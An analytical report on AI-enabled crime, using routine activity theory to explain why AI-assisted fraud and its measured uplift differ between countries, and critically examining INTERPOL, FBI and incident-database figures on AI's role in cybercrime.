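# Why AI-enabled harm differs across countries and what that implies for measuring uplift

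## What are uplift and criminal opportunity?

AI-enabled crime is any offence in which the offender used an AI system at some stage, even if the offence was possible without it. It includes fraud using cloned voices, sexual deepfakes and hacking with help from a chatbot. People in most countries can use much the same AI models, but they do not commit the same crimes with them or cause the same damage. Criminologists explain such differences by opportunity, which covers whom an offender can reach, what there is to take, how to turn it into money and who might get in the way. Researchers on AI risk also ask how much of the harm would have happened without AI, and they call the harm that AI adds uplift. Measuring uplift requires some knowledge of opportunity, because the same tool can add a lot of harm in one country and little in another.

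In one type of telephone fraud, the offender calls someone in the copied voice of a relative, describes an emergency and asks for money. *The New Actor* (Tong, 2025) reports that the FBI identified this use of AI-generated audio in 2024. Suppose a group makes 1,000 such calls in each of two countries, and in each country 40 people believe the voice and try to send $2,000. In the first country, transfers settle within seconds and banks do not check payments to new recipients, so all 40 payments arrive and the group takes $80,000. In the second country, banks hold the first payment to an unfamiliar account for a day. During that day, 30 of the 40 victims call the real relative and cancel the payment, so the group takes $20,000.

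In these invented figures, the software, script and offenders are identical, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from the banks. An instant transfer is an affordance, something a system lets its users do, and it benefits fraudsters along with everyone else. The idea of affordances goes back to James Gibson's work in 1979, and *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) applies it to generative AI. In Gibson's account, what a tool makes possible depends on its user as well as its design.

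### Routine activities and the opportunity structure

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's 1979 routine activity theory explains when a crime can happen, whereas most criminological theories have tried to explain why some people become offenders. It holds that a motivated offender and a suitable target must meet where no capable guardian is present. A guardian can be any person, rule or technical check that makes an offence harder, including the one-day hold on a payment.

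Cohen and Felson's evidence came from residential burglary in the United States, which rose between 1960 and 1970. According to Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), they attributed the rise to two changes. More homes stood empty during the day, because more people lived alone and more women went out to work, and televisions and other appliances became easier to carry. By this account, crime can grow even if the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same.

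Ronald Clarke, who had worked on the subject at the British Home Office, built a practical programme called situational crime prevention on similar ideas. It changes the immediate setting of an offence so that committing it is harder, riskier, less rewarding or less easy to excuse. The measures have to fit very specific offences. Clarke cites a study of one British city in which burglars looking for cash and jewellery mostly worked on foot in older houses near the centre, while those looking for televisions and video recorders drove out to newer suburbs. Better locks in the centre would have done little to stop the second group. For the same reason, "AI crime" is too broad a category to explain or prevent as a single thing.

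Clarke's model of the opportunity structure has three components: targets, such as cars or cash machines; victims; and facilitators, the tools of a particular crime, such as guns or credit cards. A voice-cloning program is a facilitator. The supply of all three depends on technology, transport and how people spend their days, which in turn depend on a country's economy, laws and political institutions. An opportunity structure therefore depends partly on the country. It consists of the local conditions that make an offence possible and worthwhile, including reachable victims, ways to cash out and weak protection.

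Access to a facilitator, such as a gun, can help explain why crime rates differ between countries. In the mid-1980s the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, although rates for most other crimes were similar. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, attributes the gap to gun ownership, particularly of handguns. The American excess was in gun killings, as we would expect if the supply of guns mattered. The overall ratio alone would not support this explanation, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

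### Crime at a distance

Cohen and Felson wrote about offences in which the offender is in the same place as the victim or the victim's property, but a cloned-voice call involves no shared place. The criminologist Majid Yar objected in 2005 that the theory depends on an orderly arrangement of space and time, which the internet lacks. *Guardians Upon High* (Williams, 2015) recounts that John Eck and Clarke had already proposed a fix in 2003, which was to replace the shared place with a shared network through which the offender can reach the target. Telephone and payment systems are both such networks.

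With that change, the elements carry over fairly well. In the telephone fraud, the suitable target is a person with a reachable number and money that can move quickly. Possible guardians include the phone company, the bank and a sceptical daughter in the next room. Some evidence also supports the change. In *Online Routines and Identity Theft Victimization*, Reyns (2013) analysed 5,985 respondents to the 2008 to 2009 British Crime Survey and found that people who banked, shopped, emailed or downloaded online were more likely to report identity theft. However, Williams points out that the survey question did not separate online identity theft from older kinds.

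Situational prevention worked against remote offences before the web became important. When New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the recipient where a call comes from, obscene calls seem to have fallen substantially. Clarke uses the case to challenge the assumption that such measures can't prevent sexual offences that apparently strike at random. Later, criminals in the United States copied the identities of mobile phones so that someone else paid for their calls. This fraud cost as much as $800 million in 1996. It disappeared after phone companies modified their systems, and there was no sign that offenders had moved to the next most common fraud, obtaining phone service with false identity papers.

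National institutions can also act as guardians, though their existence alone is a poor measure of protection. Williams used a 2012 survey of 26,593 people in 27 European countries to study online identity theft. How much individuals benefited from precautions such as anti-virus software varied with national conditions, including whether the country had a cyber security strategy. But *Assessing the Macro-Level Correlates of Malware Infections Using a Routine Activities Framework* (2018) reports no significant relation between the number of computer emergency response teams in a country and its reported malware infections.

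### Uplift as a counterfactual

Uplift is the harm, or success at a harmful task, that AI adds to what the same offenders would achieve without it against the same victims and defences. What they would have achieved without AI is a counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly.

In the invented example, suppose that without AI the group would have used ordinary voices and the same story, and convinced 20 people per 1,000 calls instead of 40. It would have taken $40,000 in the country with instant payments and $10,000 in the other country, where a quarter of payments survive the one-day hold. The program doubled both the number of people convinced and the amount taken, so uplift is $40,000 in the first country and $10,000 in the second. A laboratory test of persuasion would have given the same result for both countries, even though the added harm was four times as large in the first.

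The counterfactual is rarely that offenders commit no crime, because they may switch to another place, victim or method. Criminologists call this displacement. Clarke gives the example of steering-column locks, which England and Germany both made compulsory. England required them only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. Germany required them on all cars, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. The locks' effect depended on whether thieves could still find cars without them.

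Displacement can also take time to appear or to fade. From 1980 Germany progressively enforced a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Someone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, now stood out, and thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose until 1983 and bicycle thefts until 1982, but Clarke sees little if any consistent evidence of displacement to either over the whole period. A researcher who stopped in 1982 might well have concluded that thieves had switched to cars and bicycles. Measuring uplift too early could lead to the opposite mistake of missing displacement, since offenders who lose access to an AI tool may need time to find a substitute.

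People often confuse uplift with a model's capability, the use of AI in a crime, or total harm. Capability is what a model can do in a test. A model may translate a fraudulent letter perfectly into Spanish, but an offender who grew up in Madrid gains almost nothing from that. AI can also be used in a crime without providing any uplift, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a message to somebody who would have paid anyway. Total harm can also exceed the harm that AI added. In the first country above, cloned-voice calls cost victims $80,000, but attributing the whole sum to voice cloning would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

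Cybercrime research offers a precedent for the gap between use and uplift. In *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, Lusthaus (2024) describes a division that a 2013 British Home Office report made standard. Cyber-dependent crimes, such as spreading viruses, are impossible without a computer. Cyber-enabled crimes, such as fraud, existed before computers, which increase their scale or reach. Tong argues that AI-facilitated crime keeps the basic structure of cybercrime, in which a human intends the offence and takes the profit. If that is right, most AI-enabled offences have a version without AI, and uplift is the difference between the amount of crime with AI and the amount without it.

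That difference may still be large. Tong notes that AI translation has removed many of the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give away foreign offenders writing to Americans. Someone who could not have attempted a fraud without such help would otherwise have stolen nothing, so everything they steal counts as uplift.

### How well does opportunity explain differences between countries?

Researchers have tested routine activity theory across countries for decades, mostly on ordinary crime. Bennett (1991), in *Routine Activities*, assembled data on 52 nations from 1960 to 1984 and measured all of the theory's central concepts, which are how suitable targets are, how near they are to motivated offenders and how well they are guarded. The theory explained property crime better than crime against persons. It fitted best where inequality was high and where income per head was in the middle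 of the range, so it may be a weaker guide to the richest economies.

Bennett's study measured guardianship less well than its other concepts, using one indicator, the proportion of women in the workforce, where the others each had several. That indicator makes sense for burglary, where guardianship means someone being at home, but it would not capture a safeguard such as a bank's payment check.

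National crime rates also cannot show whether the people with risky routines are the ones who become victims. Stein (2010), in *Utility of Country Structure*, combined victim surveys from 47 countries with national statistics in a multilevel analysis, which separates the risk attached to a person's habits from the risk attached to living in a particular country. Habits still mattered after Stein accounted for national conditions. Economic development, the ratio of men to women and female employment also mattered, but differently for property crime and violence. Stein (2008), in *The Individual and Structural Levels of Routine Activities/Lifestyles Theory*, studied 35,423 people in 37 countries and found that national conditions altered the effect of personal routines only for property crime. For theft, the same habit can therefore be riskier in one country than in another, which is close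 to what the telephone example assumes.

The choice of countries weakens these results. Corcoran and Stark (2020), in *Regional, structural, and demographic predictors of violent victimization*, observe that the international victim survey behind most such work covers fewer than 50 countries and leans heavily towards developed Western ones. They instead used a Gallup poll of more than 200,000 people in 112 countries. Many earlier findings held up, but some did not, and region was among the strongest predictors of violent victimisation. This is a problem for any theory of opportunity, because region alone doesn't explain why victimisation differs.

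Mikkola, Oksanen and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test for online crime in *Situational and Individual Risk Factors for Cybercrime Victimization in a Cross-national Context*. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed about 1,200 people aged 15 to 25 in each of the United States, Finland, Spain and South Korea, and asked whether anyone had committed a crime against them online in the past three years. The share who said yes ranged from 4.3 per cent in South Korea to 7.9 per cent in Finland.

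Visiting the dark web and gambling sites, which the researchers used as a measure of exposure to offenders, was the only routine associated with higher risk in all four countries. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 9 raised the odds of having been a victim by between 17 per cent in Finland and 26 per cent in the United States. Sharing content on social media was linked to victimization only in Spain, and sending offensive messages only in South Korea. Loneliness, used as a measure of the absence of a guardian, was linked to it in Finland and Spain.

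Those contrasts are weak evidence of national differences in criminal opportunity. The South Korean results are based on 51 victims. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a crime, and willingness to report one may vary between cultures. The most common offences were slander and threats, so the survey provides little evidence about fraud. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that four countries are too few to analyse country-level effects. The survey ended in March 2019, more than three years before the public launch of ChatGPT.

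Results are also mixed across a larger set of countries. *Routine activity theory and malware, fraud, and spam at the national level* (Kigerl, 2021) sorted 871,146 spam emails from 2012 by country and type, covering 120 nations. Countries with a higher share of internet users had more of every type. Higher-income countries had more ordinary spam but less fraud, and national income had no significant relation to malware. Clarke (1997) warned that national crime rates rarely yield findings useful for prevention, and that studies of one offence in one kind of place are more useful. On this evidence, opportunity is a sound guide to what to look for in a country, especially for property crime, but it does not give a numerical estimate of how much harm to expect.

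### Why a rise in harm is hard to read

Researchers who want that number usually have to start from recorded harm, the part of the harm that somebody notices, reports and enters in a statistic. Suppose the recorded losses from impersonation calls in the first country double in a year, from $40,000 to $80,000. Better tools could be the cause: the group switched to cloned voices and convinced twice as many people. Or victims became easier to reach. Perhaps a new payment app brought in thousands of customers and the group, with no better technique, found twice as many people to call. (If AI translation had opened up those new victims, the increase would be uplift after all.)

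Weaker defences would produce the same figure. The bank may have been stopping half of the fraudulent payments until it dropped a check that honest customers disliked. Or losses may have been $80,000 all along, with half of the victims not reporting them until the police opened an online form. The yearly total is the same in all four cases, and more than one of these changes can happen in the same year.

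## How is AI's part in a crime counted, and can the counts be compared?

Statistics on AI-enabled crime have all the weaknesses of ordinary crime statistics and one more, because somebody has to establish that the offender used AI. On 3 August 2026, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". This widely repeated figure comes from a questionnaire about how often agencies come across AI, although a reader would assume that police had found AI in more than half of their case files.

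### What INTERPOL's 55 per cent measures

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), and 36 replied. It asked how often cybercrime cases used AI, with the options "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Eight per cent of respondents answered "frequently" and 47 per cent "occasionally". INTERPOL added the two figures and wrote that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI in some capacity.

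These appear to be percentages of countries. Three out of 36 is 8 per cent, and 17 out of 36 is 47 per cent. Together they make 20 out of 36, which would round to 56 per cent, so 55 looks like the sum of two figures that INTERPOL had already rounded. Other survey results in the report, such as 72, 89, 94 and 97 per cent, also match whole numbers of countries out of 36. Even without this match, answers such as "occasionally" are not proportions, so adding them up cannot produce a share of crimes.

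The true share of cybercrime involving AI could be very different from the survey's 55 per cent. In an invented example, all 36 countries record the same number of cybercrimes, and AI plays a part in 40 per cent of them where the agency answered "frequently", 5 per cent where it answered "occasionally" and 1 per cent everywhere else. AI would then be involved in about 6 per cent of recorded cybercrime, but the survey result would still be 55 per cent. If agencies that answered "occasionally" meant half of all cases, the true share would be much higher.

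INTERPOL has worded similar results more carefully. The same press release gives 72 per cent as the share of surveyed countries that reported scam centres. A year earlier, INTERPOL (2025) wrote that two-thirds of the African member countries surveyed put cyber-related crime at a medium-to-high share of all crime. But a June 2026 release on Asia and the South Pacific contains a similar slip. In its headline, INTERPOL (2026) put cybercrime at over 30 per cent of all recorded crime across the region. The underlying finding was that more than half of the surveyed countries had reported a share of that size.

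Other publishers then repeated the African figure as a share of crimes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* attributes 55 per cent of all reported digital crime to AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) logged the announcement as an incident in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), also attributes $484 million in losses to criminals' use of AI, but INTERPOL's report gives that sum as the reported loss from all cybercrime in Africa in 2025.

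Many of the agencies were also poorly equipped to answer the question. According to INTERPOL, only 22 per cent of digital forensic units have working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated content. The 22 per cent may also be a share of countries rather than units, since it matches eight countries out of 36. A unit without that knowledge will miss cloned voices and forged faces, and may also attribute to AI a fluent email that a person wrote. The survey is reasonable evidence that police in most of the responding countries think they are encountering AI in their cases, but its results are not comparable with percentages of cases from elsewhere.

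### From harm to statistic

Before a fraud can appear in a police count of AI-enabled crime, the victim has to notice it and report it. The police then have to recognise that the offender used AI, and someone has to code the case that way. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar funnel for databases of AI incidents, and they point out that the biases at each stage multiply. For police data, the relation is:

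recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share reported × share recognised as AI × share coded

The invented figures below show how much this can make the counts differ between two countries with the same amount of crime. Each percentage applies to the cases left after the previous step.

| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled frauds that take place | 10,000 | 10,000 |
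| Victim notices | 90% (9,000) | 80% (8,000) |
| Victim reports | 60% (5,400) | 30% (2,400) |
| Police recognise AI | 50% (2,700) | 10% (240) |
| Someone codes the case as AI | 80% (2,160) | 50% (120) |

Country A records 18 times as many cases as country B, although no single step differs by more than a factor of five. If country B trains its officers to recognise AI in 40 per cent of reported cases, its count quadruples to 480 while the amount of crime stays the same.

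Using shares instead of counts solves only part of the problem. Suppose AI is involved in 20 per cent of fraud in both countries, and victims notice and report fraud equally often whether or not it involves AI. The first two steps then don't affect AI's share, but the police steps still do. AI would appear in 8 per cent of recorded fraud in country A and 1 per cent in country B.

There is little evidence on the size of these steps. On reporting, *The Perfect Storm*, a bulletin from the fraud-prevention company ThreatMark, cites Central Bank of Ireland research in which 38 per cent of fraud victims had never reported the incident. Coding depends partly on the law, and INTERPOL notes that some African jurisdictions leave the creation of deepfakes out of their definition of cybercrime. *AI crime*, by the criminologist Marie-Helen Maras, argues that the problem is worldwide, with no standard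 categories or data collection for AI crime, and that what is known comes from criminal cases, government press releases and the news.

Counts also include some cases that did not involve AI. Maras is rightly cautious in writing that fraud victims "claimed to have heard" a loved one in distress. A frightened grandparent on a bad phone line may mistake a human impersonator for a grandchild, and a police officer who has read about voice cloning may record the call as AI-enabled fraud.

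### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints directly from the public. In its report on 2025, IC3 (2026) gave AI its own section for the first time in 25 years. The news site PPC Land reports that 22,364 of that year's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 per cent) referred to AI, and that these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (4.3 per cent).

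INTERPOL counted agencies' impressions, while the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, so the 25-fold difference between their figures doesn't show that AI is 25 times as common in African cybercrime as in American cybercrime.

According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told a technology news site that it identifies AI-related complaints from complainants' statements and the keywords they use, and that the real number could be higher. The count therefore misses people who never suspected a cloned voice. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a floor for that reason, and adds that AI came up in less than 8 per cent of investment-fraud losses. But the keywords could also bring in people who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme, even if the offender didn't use AI to run it. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, so this overcounting might be large.

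The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams are a likelier explanation than uplift for all or much of the difference, because they dominate the AI total and can cause large losses with or without AI.

The FBI did not track AI in 2024, so its figures cannot yet show a trend. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites annual reports from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for rapid growth in fraud with synthetic media and for losses in the billions. Those claims should be treated with care, because the FBI's AI total covers a single year and is below one billion dollars.

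Police complaints allow comparisons within one system, for example between types of fraud or age groups in the same year. Comparisons over time will be possible if the FBI keeps its keywords and victims do not become much quicker to suspect AI, but it seems unlikely that both conditions will hold. To compare the United States with another country, that country would have to search its complaints the same way, and its victims would have to be about as likely to complain.

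Total losses raise the same problem. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), gives $16 billion in losses from American complaints for 2024 alongside an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that scammers stole $442 billion worldwide. The American figure contains only what victims reported, so dividing it by the worldwide estimate, which gives less than 4 per cent, doesn't measure the American share of losses.

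### Incident databases

Researchers who want to cover many countries often use databases of AI incidents instead. Two of the best known, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, depend mainly on news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, which editors had sorted into 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor, which held 9,218 incidents, automatically collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to classify them.

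Some of that sixfold gap comes from how the monitor works. It processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after an event can be counted as a second incident. It also picks up stories about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

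Fraud entries have similar defects. The OECD published *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) in April and a second entry with the same title in July. The July entry combines $893 million in American losses, £1.28 billion in British fraud and a wave of gambling fraud in Africa. It counts as one incident, although it apparently includes all 22,364 of the FBI's complaints and the next entry may concern a single victim.

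The selection of cases also differs between countries. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case is most likely to be recorded when it is dramatic, plainly involves AI and has an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. Slow or private harm in a country with few reporters is unlikely to be recorded. New legal duties won't close this gap soon. Companies must report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, but no rule requires the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events.

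According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often each use leads to harm. They separated the last two for American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimate that conversations with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations on these topics grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful reply fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

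Doing the same for fraud would require the number of people whom offenders approached, which offenders do not report. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on deepfake scams and could not classify the trend. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a proxy for the number of people approached, and they call that proxy a rather weak denominator.

Trends may be easier to compare across countries than totals. If a country records the same fraction of its cases every year, that fraction cancels out when we divide one year's count by another's. Growth rates could then be comparable even between countries with very different recording habits. This requires each country's habits to stay fixed, and a police training course or a burst of press interest is enough to change them.

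### Did regulation in China reduce AI fraud?

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) uses incident counts to support a claim about national policy. It analyses 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes worldwide between 2019 and 2025 through a version of routine activity theory adapted to cybercrime. Cases increased sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became available to the public. Companies bore most of the losses at first, but both the victims and the losses shifted towards individuals. The study also finds substantial differences between countries and presents China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI-enabled fraud.

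At 24 a year worldwide, the number of cases is very small for that purpose. The FBI alone received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025. Other ways of selecting cases also give quite different totals. The privacy company Surfshark, drawing on the AI Incident Database, counted 64 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2023, 150 in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025. Fraud made up 31 per cent of these incidents, or roughly 250.

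Small counts also vary a lot by chance. In a hypothetical country, cases fall from eight one year to four the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, and each of the 12 cases was equally likely to occur in either year, a split at least that uneven would still happen 39 per cent of the time.

Changes in news coverage could still cause a larger fall in the count. PYMNTS reported that in 2023 a single Chinese case set off a discussion on the social network Weibo, under the hashtag "AI scams are exploding across the country", that drew more than 120 million views. News outlets are usually more likely to cover the first frauds of a new type than later ones. If editors lost interest around the time new rules took effect, the count would fall even if the number of frauds didn't.

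When police announce many cases at once, a database may record them as a single incident, so the count can fall even if no crime was prevented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 834*, which covers a Chinese crackdown on deepfake and voice fraud, groups many separate cases under one number because news reports had presented them together. The editors call the entry an editorial challenge. The OECD's Chinese entries are no easier to count. *AI Misuse and Fraud Prevention in China's Financial and Social Platforms* (2026) combines deepfake scams with companies' accounts of how well their anti-fraud systems work.

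Some evidence points against a lasting fall. OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Cause Financial Harm in China* (July 2026) reports several scams, along with official warnings that AI-enabled fraud is escalating. This does not refute the study, because its cases end in 2025 and officials may issue warnings whatever the trend. But it shows that the same kind of source can be used to support either a fall or a rise.

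Incident counts also do not measure exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. A rule that made voice-cloning software harder to get would reduce exposure, but a list of incidents includes only harm that somebody noticed, reported and published. China's regulation may well have worked. To find out, researchers would need a record that neither the new rules nor the news cycle affected, such as a bank's log of disputed transfers. Incident counts can establish that a type of fraud has reached a country and suggest whom it targets, but they cannot support the claim that it has declined.

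### Identity checks and victim surveys

Companies that check faces and documents when people open accounts know how many checks they ran, so they can calculate a fraud rate, which the incident databases cannot provide. Using data from one such company, Sumsub, the World Economic Forum (2025) reported that the overall fraud rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per cent while multi-step attacks, which need not involve AI, rose by 180 per cent in 2025. It took this to mean that crude, opportunistic attempts were disappearing. But the checks may equally have missed more of the good forgeries, or Sumsub's mix of clients may have changed.

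*Digital fraud at industrial scale* (Vijayan) reports that Sumsub's analysis drew on more than 4 million fraud attempts and on surveys of about 300 professionals and 1,200 users. All of those attempts reached one company's clients. The cloned-voice calls in the earlier example would not show up at all, because the victims send money from their own accounts, which pass any identity check. INTERPOL's statement that deepfake incidents rose sevenfold "throughout Africa" during 2024 has the same limit, since its source is a report by Smile ID, another identity-check company. We can use such data to compare the same clients over time. We can also compare similar clients in two countries, such as two banks of the same kind, if the company looks for fraud in the same way in both.

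Victim surveys do not rely on police records or press reports. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) asked the same questions in twelve countries, so its results do not depend on how each country's police record crime. Such surveys are probably the best basis for comparing how much fraud people experience. They measure AI's part in that fraud poorly, because most victims cannot know what software the offender used.

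Surveys can still improve the police figures. In the invented example, a survey could show that 60 per cent of the victims who noticed a fraud reported it in country A, and 30 per cent in country B. Dividing the police counts by those rates gives 3,600 and 400 cases, so the gap shrinks from eighteenfold to ninefold. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in how well officers recognise AI, which a survey of victims cannot measure. Measuring it would require playing the same recordings, some cloned and some genuine, to police in both countries and comparing how many they identify correctly.

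## How do payment systems, phone networks and identity checks shape AI-enabled fraud?

To profit from a fraud, an offender has to reach a victim, persuade them, get the payment through and cash out before anyone can take the money back. AI helps the offender much more with some of these steps than with others, and phone companies, online platforms and banks can each stop the fraud at a different point.

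### From first contact to cash

How offenders reach victims depends on which channels are open to strangers. When an offender tricks someone into sending money, British banks call it authorised fraud, because the victim approves the payment. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that 66 per cent of these cases in 2025 began online and 17 per cent over phone networks. The phone cases were larger on average and made up 28 per cent of losses, compared with 32 per cent for online cases. AI can write and translate adverts and keep many conversations going at once, but it does not supply the phone numbers or advertising accounts that offenders use to reach victims.

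AI probably helps offenders most at the persuasion stage. In business email fraud, the offender poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment, and INTERPOL describes AI-written messages that copy an executive's tone and the company's jargon. But some frauds bypass the account holder. In a SIM swap, the offender deceives or bribes a phone company employee into moving the victim's number to a SIM card the offender controls, and then receives the bank's one-time passcodes. The phone company's procedures therefore matter more than the victim's wariness.

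Many British banks run a payee check, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a false invoice, because the customer expects to pay a known supplier and the account belongs to somebody else. It does little against a fake investment firm whose account carries the name the victim expects. Loss figures are consistent with this. Redirected payments fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. Other causes are possible, but where banks use the check, an AI tool that sustains a false romance for months should be more useful to an offender than one that forges invoices.

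Cashing out usually requires accounts in other people's names. Fraudsters often use fake job adverts to recruit money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. In one Senegalese case, offenders tried to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, and the authorities froze the receiving account. AI can help offenders open new accounts by producing a face that passes a remote identity check. IT-Online reports that criminals in Africa increasingly use real people's identity details instead of inventing documents, which makes a convincing copy of the owner's face more useful.

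AI that helps fraudsters persuade victims may not increase what they keep if they can't move the extra money. Suppose a group's accounts can move $50,000 a week before banks close them, and its callers already persuade victims to send $60,000 a week. Voice cloning that doubled the amount sent would not increase what the group keeps. But a tool that got more forged faces past the identity checks for opening accounts could add up to $10,000 a week, because the group would have more accounts to move the money through.

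### How contact and payment differ between countries

*A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* provides the best comparative evidence on these stages. It covers 8,369 people in six European Union countries (Sweden, Belgium, France, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania) and in Britain, Egypt, South Africa, Indonesia, South Korea and Mexico. A polling company recruited between 504 and 782 people online in each country and weighted their answers to match the adult population, except in Mexico and South Africa, where it matched adults with internet access. On average, 15 per cent of respondents had lost money to a scam in the past year. The rate was 25 per cent in South Africa and 7 per cent in South Korea.

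The researchers ranked the countries by national income per head and compared that ranking with their rankings on other measures. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Correlation with income per head |
|---|---|
| Lost money to a scam | −0.73 |
| Most recent scam promised a job, investment or other income | −0.90 |
| First contact through social media | −0.71 |
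| First contact through a messaging app | −0.65 |
| First contact by email | +0.67 |
| Paid the scammer by mobile phone | −0.79 |
| Wanted to report the scam but did not know how | −0.82 |

If these patterns hold more widely, a tool that improved only scam emails would do most harm in richer countries, and one that ran conversations on messaging apps would do most harm in poorer ones. But twelve countries is a small sample, and the differences may be due to something that varies with income, such as how people bank. Individual countries can also depart far from the pattern. South Korea is rich, yet calls and texts were the most common first contact there, and internet channels accounted for only 30 per cent. The survey also did not ask about AI.

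The paper finds that an average of 37 per cent of victims told nobody about the scam, although its introduction puts the unreported share at half. Of those who reported it, only 27 per cent went to the authorities, and the rest told a bank, an email provider or a relative. These averages imply that the authorities hear from roughly one victim in six or seven. Among people who reported a scam, 57 per cent of South Koreans went to the authorities but only 16 per cent of South Africans, so police counts would understate South Africa's problem relative to South Korea's.

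Newer surveys give very different levels, mainly because their questions differ. In TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026), 26 per cent of consumers said they had lost money to digital fraud in the past year. IT Edge News reports that the identity-check company Sumsub found that 47 per cent of African users had experienced fraud, though they had not necessarily lost money. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator surveyed 1,448 adults in 2025, including 436 added because they were victims of authorised fraud. Without those 436, its figures imply that about 7 per cent of a representative sample had fallen victim since November 2024. None of these results is evidence of a rise or fall from the 15 per cent in the twelve-country survey.

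### Mobile money, business email and ransomware in Africa

INTERPOL's 2026 report on Africa associates mobile-money fraud with the east of the continent, business email fraud with the west, and ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) with the south. Of the three, mobile-money fraud is most clearly linked to infrastructure, because anyone who takes over a phone number that works as a bank account can empty the account. But 97 per cent of the countries that answered INTERPOL's survey reported mobile-money fraud, so it is not limited to East Africa.

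The figures for SIM-swap fraud in Kenya are much weaker evidence than they appear. INTERPOL writes that this fraud rose by 327 per cent in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and $3.8 million stolen from mobile wallets. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) gives the same percentage for the rise in investigations at one phone company, Safaricom, from 11 to 47. The 123,000 probably comes from a different, earlier crime. NTV Kenya's *Eight suspects arrested in KES 500 million Fuliza fraud scheme* describes a police case in which suspects registered SIM cards with false identity numbers and used over 123,000 new phone numbers to take out overdraft loans in January 2022. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* converts INTERPOL's $3.8 million to 491.6 million shillings, close to the 500 million in the police case. If INTERPOL's figures do come from that case, the phone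 numbers were newly registered rather than hijacked, and the money was stolen from the lender rather than from mobile wallets.

INTERPOL, citing Microsoft, calls West Africa the most active region for business email fraud. But it also cites the security company TrendAI, which found that 70 per cent of detections originated in South Africa and 29 per cent in Nigeria. Both sources describe where the offenders or their accounts are. The South African groups that Microsoft tracks mainly target companies in the United States, so where offenders are based is weak evidence of how well African companies protect their own payments.

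The ransomware figures depend heavily on where TrendAI has customers. South Africa accounts for 92 per cent of its African detections. Cabo Verde comes second with 16,997, almost three times Nigeria's 5,822. Cabo Verde has about half a million people and Nigeria more than 200 million, so Cabo Verde's rate per person is over a thousand times Nigeria's. This gap more likely reflects a few well-monitored networks in Cabo Verde than a national wave of ransomware.

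South Africa's lead is probably real but exaggerated. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet rather than relying on customers' computers, found 43.6 per cent of Africa's vulnerable systems in South Africa. That fits a country with many connected organisations, but it is less than half the share in TrendAI's data. INTERPOL says it used company data to eliminate reporting bias in its survey, but those data have their own bias. INTERPOL could reduce that bias by dividing each country's detections by its number of protected computers.

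### Did Nigeria's SIM rule push fraud into other countries?

Nigeria requires every SIM card to be linked to a verified national identity number, which makes anonymous phone lines harder to get. INTERPOL writes that the policy significantly reduced fraud in 2024 and that hotspots shifted in 2025 to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where offenders exploited weaker identity checks. If so, the policy displaced some fraud to other countries.

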